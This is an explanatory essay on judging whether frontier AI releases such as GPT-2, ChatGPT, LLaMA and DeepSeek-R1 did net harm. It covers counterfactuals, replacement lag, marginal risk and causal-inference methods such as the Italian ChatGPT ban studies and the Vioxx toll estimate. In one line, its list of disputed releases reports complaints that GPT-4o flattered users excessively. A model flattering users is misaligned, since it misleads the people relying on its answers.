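# Did Past Frontier AI Model Releases Do Net Harm?

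## What does it mean to say that a release did net harm?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it appears. Its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or China's DeepSeek. A release lets people outside the developer use the model. Disputes over whether particular releases left the world worse off go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for most of the year because it feared misuse. The disputes mostly concern four effects. A release may lead rivals to build or ship models sooner, or with less testing (race acceleration). It may spread the model's abilities to other developers and users (capability diffusion). The model may also harm people, through misuse or otherwise, and it may benefit people.

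A release did net harm if the world is worse than it would have been without the release. Nobody can observe that other world, so the claim always rests partly on an estimate of what would have happened.

### Forms of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges models by how much access outsiders have to them. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. Some models, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, are available only through an application. Others, such as Claude 4, answer requests from customers' own software through a programming interface (an API). Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own purposes. An open-weight model, such as Llama 4 or DeepSeek-R1, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A few developers also publish the training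 data and code. In a staged release, the developer gives access to selected users first and widens it later.

These forms differ in how far a developer can reverse a release. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it or correct a fault for every user at once. Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The effects of an open-weight release can therefore continue for as long as someone finds the model useful, whatever the developer later learns about it.

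### Net effect

Let W(R) stand for the sum of all outcomes in the world where the release took place, where benefits count as positive and harms as negative. Let W(C) stand for the same sum in the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the release not taken place, or had it taken place later or in another form. Then

net effect = W(R) − W(C)

and the release did net harm if the result is below zero.

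Subtracting what would have happened anyway removes much of what people credit to releases or blame on them. For instance, public concern about AI rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If another chatbot would have caused the same concern a year later, the release's effect on public awareness is an extra year of concern, plus whatever people did with that year.

People arguing about AI companies often conflate four claims that need different counterfactuals: that a release did harm, that training the model did harm, that the developer's existence does harm, and that AI progress as a whole does harm.

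Judging a release means comparing the actual world with one in which the model exists but outsiders cannot use it, whereas judging the decision to train the model means comparing the actual world with one in which the model does not exist. Those two hypothetical worlds differ in what an unreleased model does inside the company or after someone steals it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats internal use as a source of risk in its own right. It requires Anthropic's published risk reports to cover some models that only the company's staff use, including any that do large-scale autonomous research. Staff at the companies also treat release and training as separate decisions. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays reporting by the news site Axios that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are debating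 whether to keep future models for internal use and also whether to train new ones at all.

A developer affects the world through its research, its lobbying and the pressure it puts on competitors, as well as through its releases. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals would overtake them. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is in practice the same as an openly domineering race for AI supremacy. An evaluator who measured only the net effect of the release would mostly miss this objection, because releasing a model just before rivals release equivalents changes little. Buterin objects to the earlier decision to race, and to assess that decision an evaluator has to imagine the world without the racing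 company.

Whether AI progress as a whole does net harm is an even broader question. Someone can consistently think that AI does more harm than good but that a particular release made no difference, or that AI is good overall but one release was regrettable.

### Replacement lag

Replacement lag is the time until another developer would have offered an equivalent capability anyway. Suppose misuse of a newly released model does 10 units of harm a month, and a rival would have released an equivalent model six months later. Over three years, the misuse does 360 units of harm. Without the release, the same misuse would have started six months later and done 300. The release therefore accounts for 60 units, which is the monthly harm multiplied by the lag.

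Benefits shrink in the same way. If the model brings 15 units of benefit a month, users gain 540 units over three years, but they would have gained 450 of those from the rival's model. The release therefore accounts for 90 units of benefit and 60 of harm, a net effect of +30. An evaluator who discounts only the misuse gets +480, and one who discounts only the benefits gets −270. With steady monthly rates, the length of the lag changes the size of the net effect but not its sign, because it multiplies harms and benefits equally. The sign can change only if the rival's model would have differed, or if the release has effects that the rival's model would not have reproduced.

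One obvious difference between the two models could be their safeguards. If the rival's stricter model would have allowed only 7 units of misuse a month, and misusers stay with the looser model even after the rival ships, the release accounts for 3 more units in each of the remaining 30 months, which raises the total from 60 to 150.

Race acceleration also complicates the calculation. Suppose the release alarms the rival into shipping after three months instead of six. An evaluator who uses the actual three-month lag will attribute only 30 units of misuse to the release, even though the release itself shortened the lag. The lag should run to the date when the rival would have shipped without the release, so the figure stays at 60. If the rival's next model also arrives three months early and raises misuse by 20 units a month, the release accounts for another 60 units, or 120 in all. The benefits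 of that next model also arrive early and should be counted against the harm.

Delay can also prevent harm, rather than only postponing it as in the simple example. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap in cyber capability between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If they use the time well, misuse does less harm per month once it begins. In that case, a release that shortens the gap does more harm than the simple multiplication suggests.

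### The choice of counterfactual

The comparison so far has been with no release at all, but developers usually have other options. Tse and colleagues argue that the question is often which release channel to use. Their example is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights last.

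The numbers above show how much the choice matters. In this example, the same release produces 10 units of misuse and 15 of benefit a month, and a rival is due after six months. But a restricted release was also possible, and would have held misuse to 4 units a month and benefits to 13 until the rival shipped its unrestricted model.

| Counterfactual | Misuse added by the release | Benefit added by the release | Net effect |
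|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Release two months later | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Restricted release | 36 | 12 | −24 |

The release is the same in every row, but it did net good compared with no release and net harm compared with a restricted release. A claim of net harm is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. Comparing the release with no release shows whether the world would have been better off if the developer had kept the model to itself. To judge whether the developer chose well, an evaluator should compare the release with the best option available to the developer, which in this example was the restricted release.

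### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

Before a release, developers and governments often ask about its marginal risk, the risk it would add beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that this was the way to assess the risks of greater openness. Marginal risk is narrower than net effect because it leaves out benefits. It is also a forecast, and its baseline is usually what is already available, whereas replacement lag depends on what rivals were about to ship. A model with new and dangerous abilities can have a high marginal risk on the day of release and still do little net harm if a rival would have released a similar model three weeks later.

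Whether a release did net harm depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines in use: human performance, the models available in some earlier year, the developer's own previous model, and competitors' models. They found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Meta's framework went furthest, because a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.

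Other industries use relative standards too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This principle stops risk from rising. The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that a rule that tolerates a small increase with every release lets risk rise. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that increments from successive releases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk", even if each one looks acceptable.

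If regulators accept any release that raises total risk by no more than 5 percent over its current level, twenty releases that each add the full 5 percent will multiply the risk by about 2.65 without breaking the rule. Under a fixed ceiling of 50 percent above the starting level, the ninth release would break the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns more generally that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in overall risk. The polemical essay *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. It also notes that if ten companies each add 1 percent a month, the total grows by about 10 percent a month.

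The usual remedy is to use a fixed baseline as well as a moving one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and asked them to state which. Anthropic's current policy uses both kinds of baseline. It defines one threshold for biological and chemical weapons relative to a world with only the best models of 2023. It also lets the company justify going ahead partly on the ground that other developers pose similar risks anyway. In that case, Anthropic promises to analyse its competitors and the benefits of proceeding. If the argument is a major part of the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even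 where its own share is small.

Anthropic says it made the change because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace. That may be true, but it is a claim about the good a developer does by staying in business, and the small marginal risk of the developer's next model is not evidence for that claim.

The calculation of a release's net effect can still be correct, but a small added risk doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. To avoid drawing that conclusion, an evaluator can also report the level of risk that the whole series of releases has reached.

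### Several developers who each call themselves replaceable

Suppose two developers release equivalent models on the same day, and misusers would do the same damage with either one. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. If we count only the difference each release made, we assign the damage to neither developer, even though it occurred.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines over a career. Exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer, so each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions still hold all of them liable, dropping the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

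Such perfect redundancy is probably rarer among AI models than developers suggest. Williams and colleagues argue that one company's lower safeguards add no misuse only if bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They call the last condition unlikely. Accidental harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed, so a second model with weak safeguards harms additional people.

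When developers really are redundant, the marginal risks they each admit to can add up to far less than the total risk. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagines developers who each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed has a 10 percent chance of having made its AI safe. The chance of disaster is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.28 percent with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. But any of the three can claim to be the third, and if they all do, together they accept responsibility for only 8.64 of the 89.28 points.

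Shared attribution divides the whole effect among those who contributed to it. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages that amount over every possible order of arrival. For n contributors, with v(S) as the effect that a group S would have had by itself, contributor i receives

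φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. In the commenter's example each developer's share is 29.76 points, and the three shares add up to the full 89.28. In the asbestos case each mine receives a fifth.

The method gives a very different answer in the earlier example of the six-month lag. Over three years, the model from the first developer (A) alone leads to 360 units of misuse, the model from the rival (B) alone leads to 300, and the two together lead to 360. A adds 360 units if it arrives first in the imagined order and 60 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, 210. B adds 300 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its share is 150. The ordinary counterfactual attributes 60 units to A and none to B, which leaves 300 unassigned.

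Both figures for A are correct, but they measure different things. If A alone had held back, there would have been 60 fewer units of misuse, which is A's net effect. The 210 units are A's share of responsibility, which is more useful for apportioning liability or asking what the industry owes. One weakness of Shapley values is that the shares depend on whom the evaluator counts as a contributor, so adding the misusers or the chipmakers would shrink every developer's share. Another is that they require estimates of several counterfactual worlds rather than one. When developers could have agreed to hold back together, the evaluator can also compare the actual world with one in which none of them released. In that comparison, the developers as a group account for all 360 units. *marginal risk is bs* argues that judging each company by its own marginal effect takes the failure to coordinate for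 granted.

### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A release can do net harm without having been a mistake. Suppose a developer has good reason to expect a 90 percent chance of 20 units of net benefit and a 10 percent chance of 50 units of net harm. The expected value is +13, and releasing is defensible if the worst case is tolerable, but one time in ten the release will do net harm. Suppose another developer releases a model with a 70 percent chance of 10 units of net benefit and a 30 percent chance of 100 units of net harm. The expected value is −23, yet the release will usually do net good. To judge the decision to release, an evaluator has to ask what the developer knew or could have found out at the time, and what other options it had.

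Safety regulation in older industries works on this basis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* quotes a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft that falls short of the standard is unsafe even if it lands. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra precautions apply. Developers seldom state how likely harm is, which makes their past decisions harder to judge.

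A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the feared harm is rare and very large. If each release carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 55 percent chance that thirty releases would pass without one. Observed outcomes can therefore show that a release did harm, but for catastrophic risks they are little help in judging whether it was reasonable to take the chance.

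### The releases in dispute

Seven releases supply most of the evidence on these questions:

- GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019), a text generator that OpenAI released in stages.
- ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022), the chatbot that brought language models to a mass public.
- LLaMA (Meta, February 2023), a family of models whose weights leaked after Meta shared them with researchers.
- Claude 3 (Anthropic, March 2024), a family of closed models that competed with the best then available.
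- GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024), a model used in ChatGPT that later drew complaints of excessive flattery.
- DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025), an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026), a closed model with strong cyber abilities that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

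## Which evaluation methods can find a release's effect?

No experiment can settle whether one of these seven releases did net harm. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a model or do without it, which shows how useful the model is to them, but they cannot observe what the world would have been like without the release. Economists and epidemiologists have the same problem when they study a law, a merger or a drug already on sale. They estimate what would have happened otherwise from things they can observe, such as the trend before the event or a similar group that the event did not reach. Every such estimate needs an assumption that data can support but cannot prove.

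Researchers have so far applied these methods mainly to ChatGPT, and mainly to everyday activity such as forum posts, computer code and share trading.

### Interrupted time series

The simplest method compares the world before and after a release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) did this for Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions with an accepted answer fell from 212,775 before ChatGPT's launch to 157,187 after it, a drop of 26 percent. But weekly posts had already been falling by roughly 7,000 a year since 2016, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), so part of the drop would have happened anyway.

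An interrupted time series removes the existing trend. The evaluator fits a line to the period before the event, extends it, and treats the gap between the extended line and the actual figures as the effect. A common version is

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + seasonal terms + error

where Y(t) is the outcome in week t, T is the week of the release, and D(t) is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The old trend is a + b·t, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. The estimated effect k weeks after the release is c + d·k.

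Stack Overflow had about 60,000 posts a week when ChatGPT appeared and about 40,000 six months later. At the earlier rate of decline, the weekly count would have fallen by about 3,500, to 56,500. The rough effect is therefore a drop of 16,500 posts a week, or 29 percent.

This figure is right only if the old trend would have continued without the release. A slump in programmer hiring in the same months would look exactly like an effect of ChatGPT. Researchers can test for such coincidences by checking outcomes that the event should not have affected. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007) found that stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5 percent while the painkiller Vioxx was on sale. Stays for appendicitis, for pneumonia and influenza, and for abdominal aortic aneurysm did not follow the same pattern, so a general rise in hospital use is an unlikely explanation.

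Another test is whether the effect is larger where the cause should be stronger. ChatGPT had the most training data for the programming languages with the most public code. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a separate time series for each of 69 languages and found that Stack Overflow posts fell more steeply for languages with more public code (a correlation of −0.45). A general decline of the site would not obviously produce that pattern.

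### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences replaces the extended trend with a comparison group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose a forum falls from 1,000 posts a week to 700 after a release, while a similar forum whose users cannot get the model falls from 500 to 450. Subtracting the second forum's fall of 50 from the first's fall of 300 gives an effect of 250 fewer posts a week. This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the release both forums would have changed by the same number of posts. If the evaluator instead assumes they would have changed by the same percentage, the first forum would have fallen by 10 percent to 900, and the effect is 200 fewer posts a week. Evaluators usually check that the two groups moved together before the release. This supports the assumption, but the groups could still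 have diverged afterwards for some reason other than the release.

For Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose four comparison sites. Two were forums for university and research mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. The others were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The researchers analysed 48 weeks before the launch and 25 weeks after it with the model

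log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after launch)

and estimated β at −0.163. Since 1 − e^(−0.163) is about 0.15, posting fell by an average of 15 percent relative to the other sites. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5 to 24 percent. Week-by-week estimates grew as people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

The researchers call 25 percent a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too and the method subtracts that loss. They ended the analysis in May 2023. After that, better models spread, including some available in Russia and China, and models improved at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer showed what a forum without ChatGPT would look like.

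### The Italian ban

A ban can also create a comparison group. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and the service returned in late April. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Austrian and French users, more than 8,000 people in all. It reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure came from one measure, the chance that a user with an organisational affiliation published a finished version of some software on a given day. The chance averaged 2.4 percent, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

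*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version with a study of over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban with the Monday to Thursday after it. The quantity and quality of overall output did not change significantly, though Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a logged bug or task). For two working days, less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something. They suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but could not rule out that ChatGPT had simply been a distraction. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis with false dates (the weekend before the real window and the week before Easter 2022) and did not find the same pattern.

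*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over sixteen weeks, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It found that when Italians lost access, their coding activity fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. Reviews and discussions of other people's code rose by 9.6 percent when access returned. In this study novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short for studying software work, which proceeds in cycles of design, coding and testing.

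Studies of the same ban, on the same website and with the same method, thus estimated changes of −50 percent, no overall change and −6.4 percent. The estimates differ because the studies used different outcomes, time windows and comparison countries. Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing their choices before they see most of the data. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) similarly kept 60 percent of the Reddit communities it studied out of all exploratory work. The estimated change in posting was about +9 percent in those communities and close to zero in the rest.

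The effect of a ban is also narrower than the effect of a release. In Italy, searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. The ban therefore shows what programmers lost when one chatbot became harder to reach for a month. Bonabi and colleagues prefer to study a loss of access rather than gradual adoption because everyone loses the tool at once, whereas early adopters may differ from those who wait. But someone who has reorganised their work around a tool may lose more when it disappears than they gained when it arrived.

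### Outages and staggered rollouts

Outages are shorter but more frequent shocks. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, measured trading by individual investors in five-minute intervals and found that volume was 5.6 percent lower during ChatGPT outages. The result held without days that had company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also found less trading during outages, especially in the shares of companies that had just published news. They used eight major outages, according to Singapore Management University.

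Outages can also help separate the effect of a tool from the qualities of the people who choose it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) reports that hedge funds which adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percent a year higher than those that did not. Better-run funds might both adopt AI sooner and earn more, so the paper used outages as a second source of evidence. But an outage of a few hours shows how much people rely on a model that day, and gives little evidence of what they would be doing if it had never been released.

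A staggered rollout is closer to a release, because some people get access for the first time while others wait. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions eleven weeks before Australians got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the control from October to mid-December 2023. The tool changed how petitions were worded but did not make them more successful. The study counted everyone with access as treated, whether or not they used the tool, which avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones. The effect of access is also the right quantity for judging a release, because a developer decides who gets access but not who uses the tool.

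### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single group resembles the treated one, but a weighted average of several groups does. In a synthetic control, the evaluator chooses weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so that the average tracks the treated group as closely as possible before the event. For example, a forum's posting history might match 60 percent of forum A's plus 40 percent of forum B's. If A averages 800 posts after the event and B averages 500, the estimated counterfactual is 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 500 = 680 posts. If the treated forum actually averages 580, the estimated effect is −100 posts.

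The evaluator must assume that a mixture of comparison groups that matched the affected group before the event would have kept matching it without the event, and that the event did not affect the comparison groups. To check whether a gap between the affected group and the mixture could be chance, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each comparison group as if the event had affected that group. If many of these gaps are as large as the real one, the result is weak.

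Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a synthetic control and found that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 20 percent within fifteen weeks of ChatGPT's launch. That is close to the difference-in-differences result from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, and agreement between methods with different assumptions is better evidence than either alone. But Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall in posts by new users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that new users' posts fell by only 8 percent and those of inexperienced and experienced users by more than 20 percent. ChatGPT's effect on total posting is therefore better established than its effect on the supply of newcomers, which matters more for the site's future.

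### Event studies of share prices and investment

Share prices respond within minutes, so they can isolate a release from other news more easily than slower data can. The evaluator first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then calculates its abnormal return on the day of the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat and β is its sensitivity to the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a share that falls 3 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent has an abnormal return of −4.2 percent. The total effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

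*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 percent during the ChatGPT ban. *A trillion dollars race* (Pietrzak) studied US companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023, and found that technology companies' shares consistently gained, while financial and energy companies faced greater risk.

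These results measure an event's effect only if it surprised investors, no other important news arrived in the same days, and investors judged its consequences correctly. A release that leaks may barely move prices on release day. Share prices also reflect the expected profits of listed companies and leave out harm to everyone else. If a chipmaker's shares jump after a release, investors may expect rival developers to buy more chips, which would be indirect evidence that the release sped up the race between developers. But they may equally expect more customers for AI in general.

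An evaluator can apply the same idea to investment by comparing rival developers' spending after a release with the spending they had forecast to shareholders before it. But companies report spending only quarterly, so several releases usually fall between one figure and the next.

### Process tracing

For a one-off event, such as a rival's decision to bring forward a launch, there may be no similar cases to average over. Historians and political scientists study such events with process tracing. The evaluator writes down each step of the proposed causal chain and works out what evidence each step should have left, does the same for alternative explanations, and looks for evidence that distinguishes between them.

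Suppose someone claims that one developer's release made another ship two months early. If the claim is true, the second developer must have planned on a later date before the release, so a plan from that time that already contained the earlier date would refute it. Finding the later date is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because schedules change for many reasons. A written order to staff to cut testing in response to the release would be much stronger evidence. If an evaluator starts with even odds, and thinks such an order would turn up 40 percent of the time if the claim were true and 5 percent if it were false, finding one raises the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent.

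The result is only as reliable as the list of rival explanations and the available records. Executives may credit a competitor for a decision they had already made, and companies can keep embarrassing messages private. Failing to find a message that supports the claim is therefore weak evidence against it, unless the evaluator could search where the message would have been.

### Why frontier releases are hard to evaluate

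Frontier releases usually reach most of the world at once. ChatGPT was unavailable in some countries, such as China, Russia and Iran, but mostly for political reasons, and those countries differ from others in many ways that could affect the outcome. Comparing countries also misses any effect that is the same everywhere. If a model raised online fraud by 10 percent in every country, the comparison would find no effect.

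Rivals also respond to a release, which contaminates the best comparison groups. Suppose a release leads its developer's closest competitor to cut eight weeks of safety testing, and an evaluator compares that competitor with a third developer. If the third developer also cut six weeks in response, the difference-in-differences estimate is two weeks, even though the true effects were eight and six weeks. The method is least accurate when a release leads many developers to race faster.

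Launches also cluster. The Italian ban began within weeks of the launches of GPT-4, Claude and Bard, so no study of that spring can cleanly separate one model's effect from the others'. Separating effects has become harder over time. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* ended its main window six months after the launch, and its later window, in 2024 and 2025, could not isolate ChatGPT's effect because Google had changed its search results. Google had begun to put AI summaries above the results, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit, and to show Reddit threads more prominently, which sent more people there. An evaluator can still estimate the joint effect of several changes.

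The worst outcomes are too rare for statistics to reliably detect a release's effect on them. Suppose a type of serious cyberattack happens five times a year on average, and a release raises that to seven. Even without the release, chance alone would produce seven or more attacks in about 24 percent of years, so we couldn't tell from one bad year whether the average had risen by 40 percent. If a type of disaster has never happened, there is no earlier rate to use for comparison.

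Even a perfect estimate of the effect of access to a model does not by itself give the net effect of its release. If a rival would soon have offered an equivalent model, the evaluator has to count only the effect during the replacement lag, the time before the rival's model would have become available. None of the methods above estimates that lag on its own.

### Merger retrospectives

Competition authorities have long checked their decisions after the fact. When a US authority lets two companies merge, it predicts that prices will not rise much. A merger retrospective tests this by comparing price changes in the affected markets with changes in similar markets that had no merger. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists 30 retrospectives by its own economists, starting with a 1984 study of the microfilm industry. Other reviews are less formal. Farrell, Pautler and Vita (2009), in *Economics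 at the FTC*, describe reviews ranging from subjective reports of interviews to statistical analyses of prices.

According to the FTC, merger retrospectives can show whether the agency has approved too many harmful mergers and can test its forecasting tools. The economist Christopher Garmon estimated actual price changes after 28 hospital mergers and compared them with the predictions of several screening methods. Newer methods, which estimate how much bargaining power the merged hospitals gain, were more accurate at identifying harmful mergers than traditional measures of market concentration. If AI developers predicted before release how much a model would raise, for example, the success rate of phishing attacks, their forecasts could be scored in the same way.

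*Do retail mergers affect competition?* (Hosken, Olson and Smith, 2018), a study of supermarkets, reports that the main criticism of difference-in-differences concerns the decision to merge. Companies choose when and where to merge, so the markets they choose may already have been changing differently from the comparison markets. Developers likewise choose when to release a model, often when the whole field is advancing quickly. A burst of rival models after a release may partly result from the same technical progress that made the release possible.

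Merger economists also have advantages that AI evaluators lack, such as many local hospital markets, each with prices. Even so, the FTC acknowledges that most retrospectives cover short-run prices and that there is much less evidence on innovation, which changes more slowly. Some critics add that studies of individual mergers cannot show whether lax enforcement has raised market power across the economy. Careful studies of single AI releases could likewise miss the cumulative effect of many releases.

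### The Vioxx estimate

Drug safety research offers a way to turn a measured risk into a number of people harmed. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug over heart risks. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) studied 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation, who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers. They identified 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, matched each with up to four controls of the same age, sex and region, and compared which drugs the two groups were taking. After adjusting for other risks, they found that the odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with Vioxx as with its main competitor, celecoxib. At high doses the ratio was 3.58, but only ten cases and eight controls had taken high doses, and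 the 95 percent confidence interval was 1.27 to 10.11.

To estimate the national toll, Graham and colleagues used higher relative risks from two of Merck's own randomised trials, which were 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses. For each dose,

excess cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

American pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6 percent of them for high doses. Background rates of heart attack in comparable patients ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 person-years. If each prescription covered an average of 25 days of use, an assumption that closely reproduces the published result, total use was 7.3 million person-years.

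| | High dose | Standard dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years of use | 1.286 million | 6.022 million | 7.308 million |
| Relative risk minus 1 | 4 | 1 | |
| Excess cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | 40,600 | 47,600 | 88,200 |
| Excess cases at 12.4 per 1,000 | 63,800 | 74,700 | 138,500 |

The published estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases depends heavily on the relative risks used. Using the risks from the Kaiser study instead gave nearly 28,000, which Graham (2004) called extremely conservative in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. The relative risk also depends on the comparison drug. The trial that found a fivefold risk compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, which Merck argued protected the heart. If so, part of the fivefold difference would have been a benefit of naproxen. The Kaiser study found no such protection.

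*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026) uses a cruder calculation. It multiplies 80 million users worldwide by 16 excess events per 1,000 trial patients to get a possible 1.3 million extra events. This method can easily inflate the total because it treats everyone who ever took Vioxx as if they had the same exposure as patients in a three-year trial.

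An AI version would need data on how long and how intensively people used a particular model, the background rate of the harm, and users' risk relative to similar people who did not use it. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot amounts to 2 million person-years, psychiatric emergencies normally occur 5 times per 1,000 person-years, and heavy use multiplies that rate by 1.2. The excess is 2 million × 0.005 × 0.2, or 2,000 emergencies. If the same people would otherwise have used a rival chatbot that multiplied the rate by 1.15, 1,500 of the excess emergencies would have happened anyway, and the release accounts for the other 500.

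The relative risk would be the hardest part to obtain. People in distress may turn to chatbots more often, which would make the chatbot look dangerous even if it had no effect. The Kaiser researchers could adjust for earlier hospital stays and prescriptions, and they telephoned 817 patients to check that smoking and aspirin use did not explain their results. For AI, developers hold the usage records and health services hold the medical ones, so someone would have to link the two while protecting patients' privacy. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute because, in drug safety, they miss an estimated 90 percent or more of serious reactions.

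The formula also works only when the user is the person harmed, which excludes people who lose money to scams written with a model. For that kind of misuse, an evaluator has to estimate how many scams used the model and how many of those would have succeeded without it.

### Matching methods to effects

Different effects leave different kinds of evidence, so an evaluator of one release will usually need several methods.

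| Effect | Best available method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Race acceleration | Process tracing with dated internal plans, supported by event studies of share prices and investment | Developers keep the plans private, and executives may misstate their reasons |
| Capability diffusion | Process tracing of how rivals built their models, plus interrupted time series of rivals' capabilities | Rivals would have improved anyway, and launches cluster |
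| Common misuse, such as fraud | Interrupted time series, checked against crimes that AI should not affect | Several models arrive together, and victims underreport |
| Harm to users | Relative risk multiplied by exposure, as in the Vioxx estimate | Vulnerable people may use the model more |
| Benefits to users and businesses | Difference-in-differences with staggered rollouts, bans or outages | Short interruptions with substitutes available differ from never having the model |
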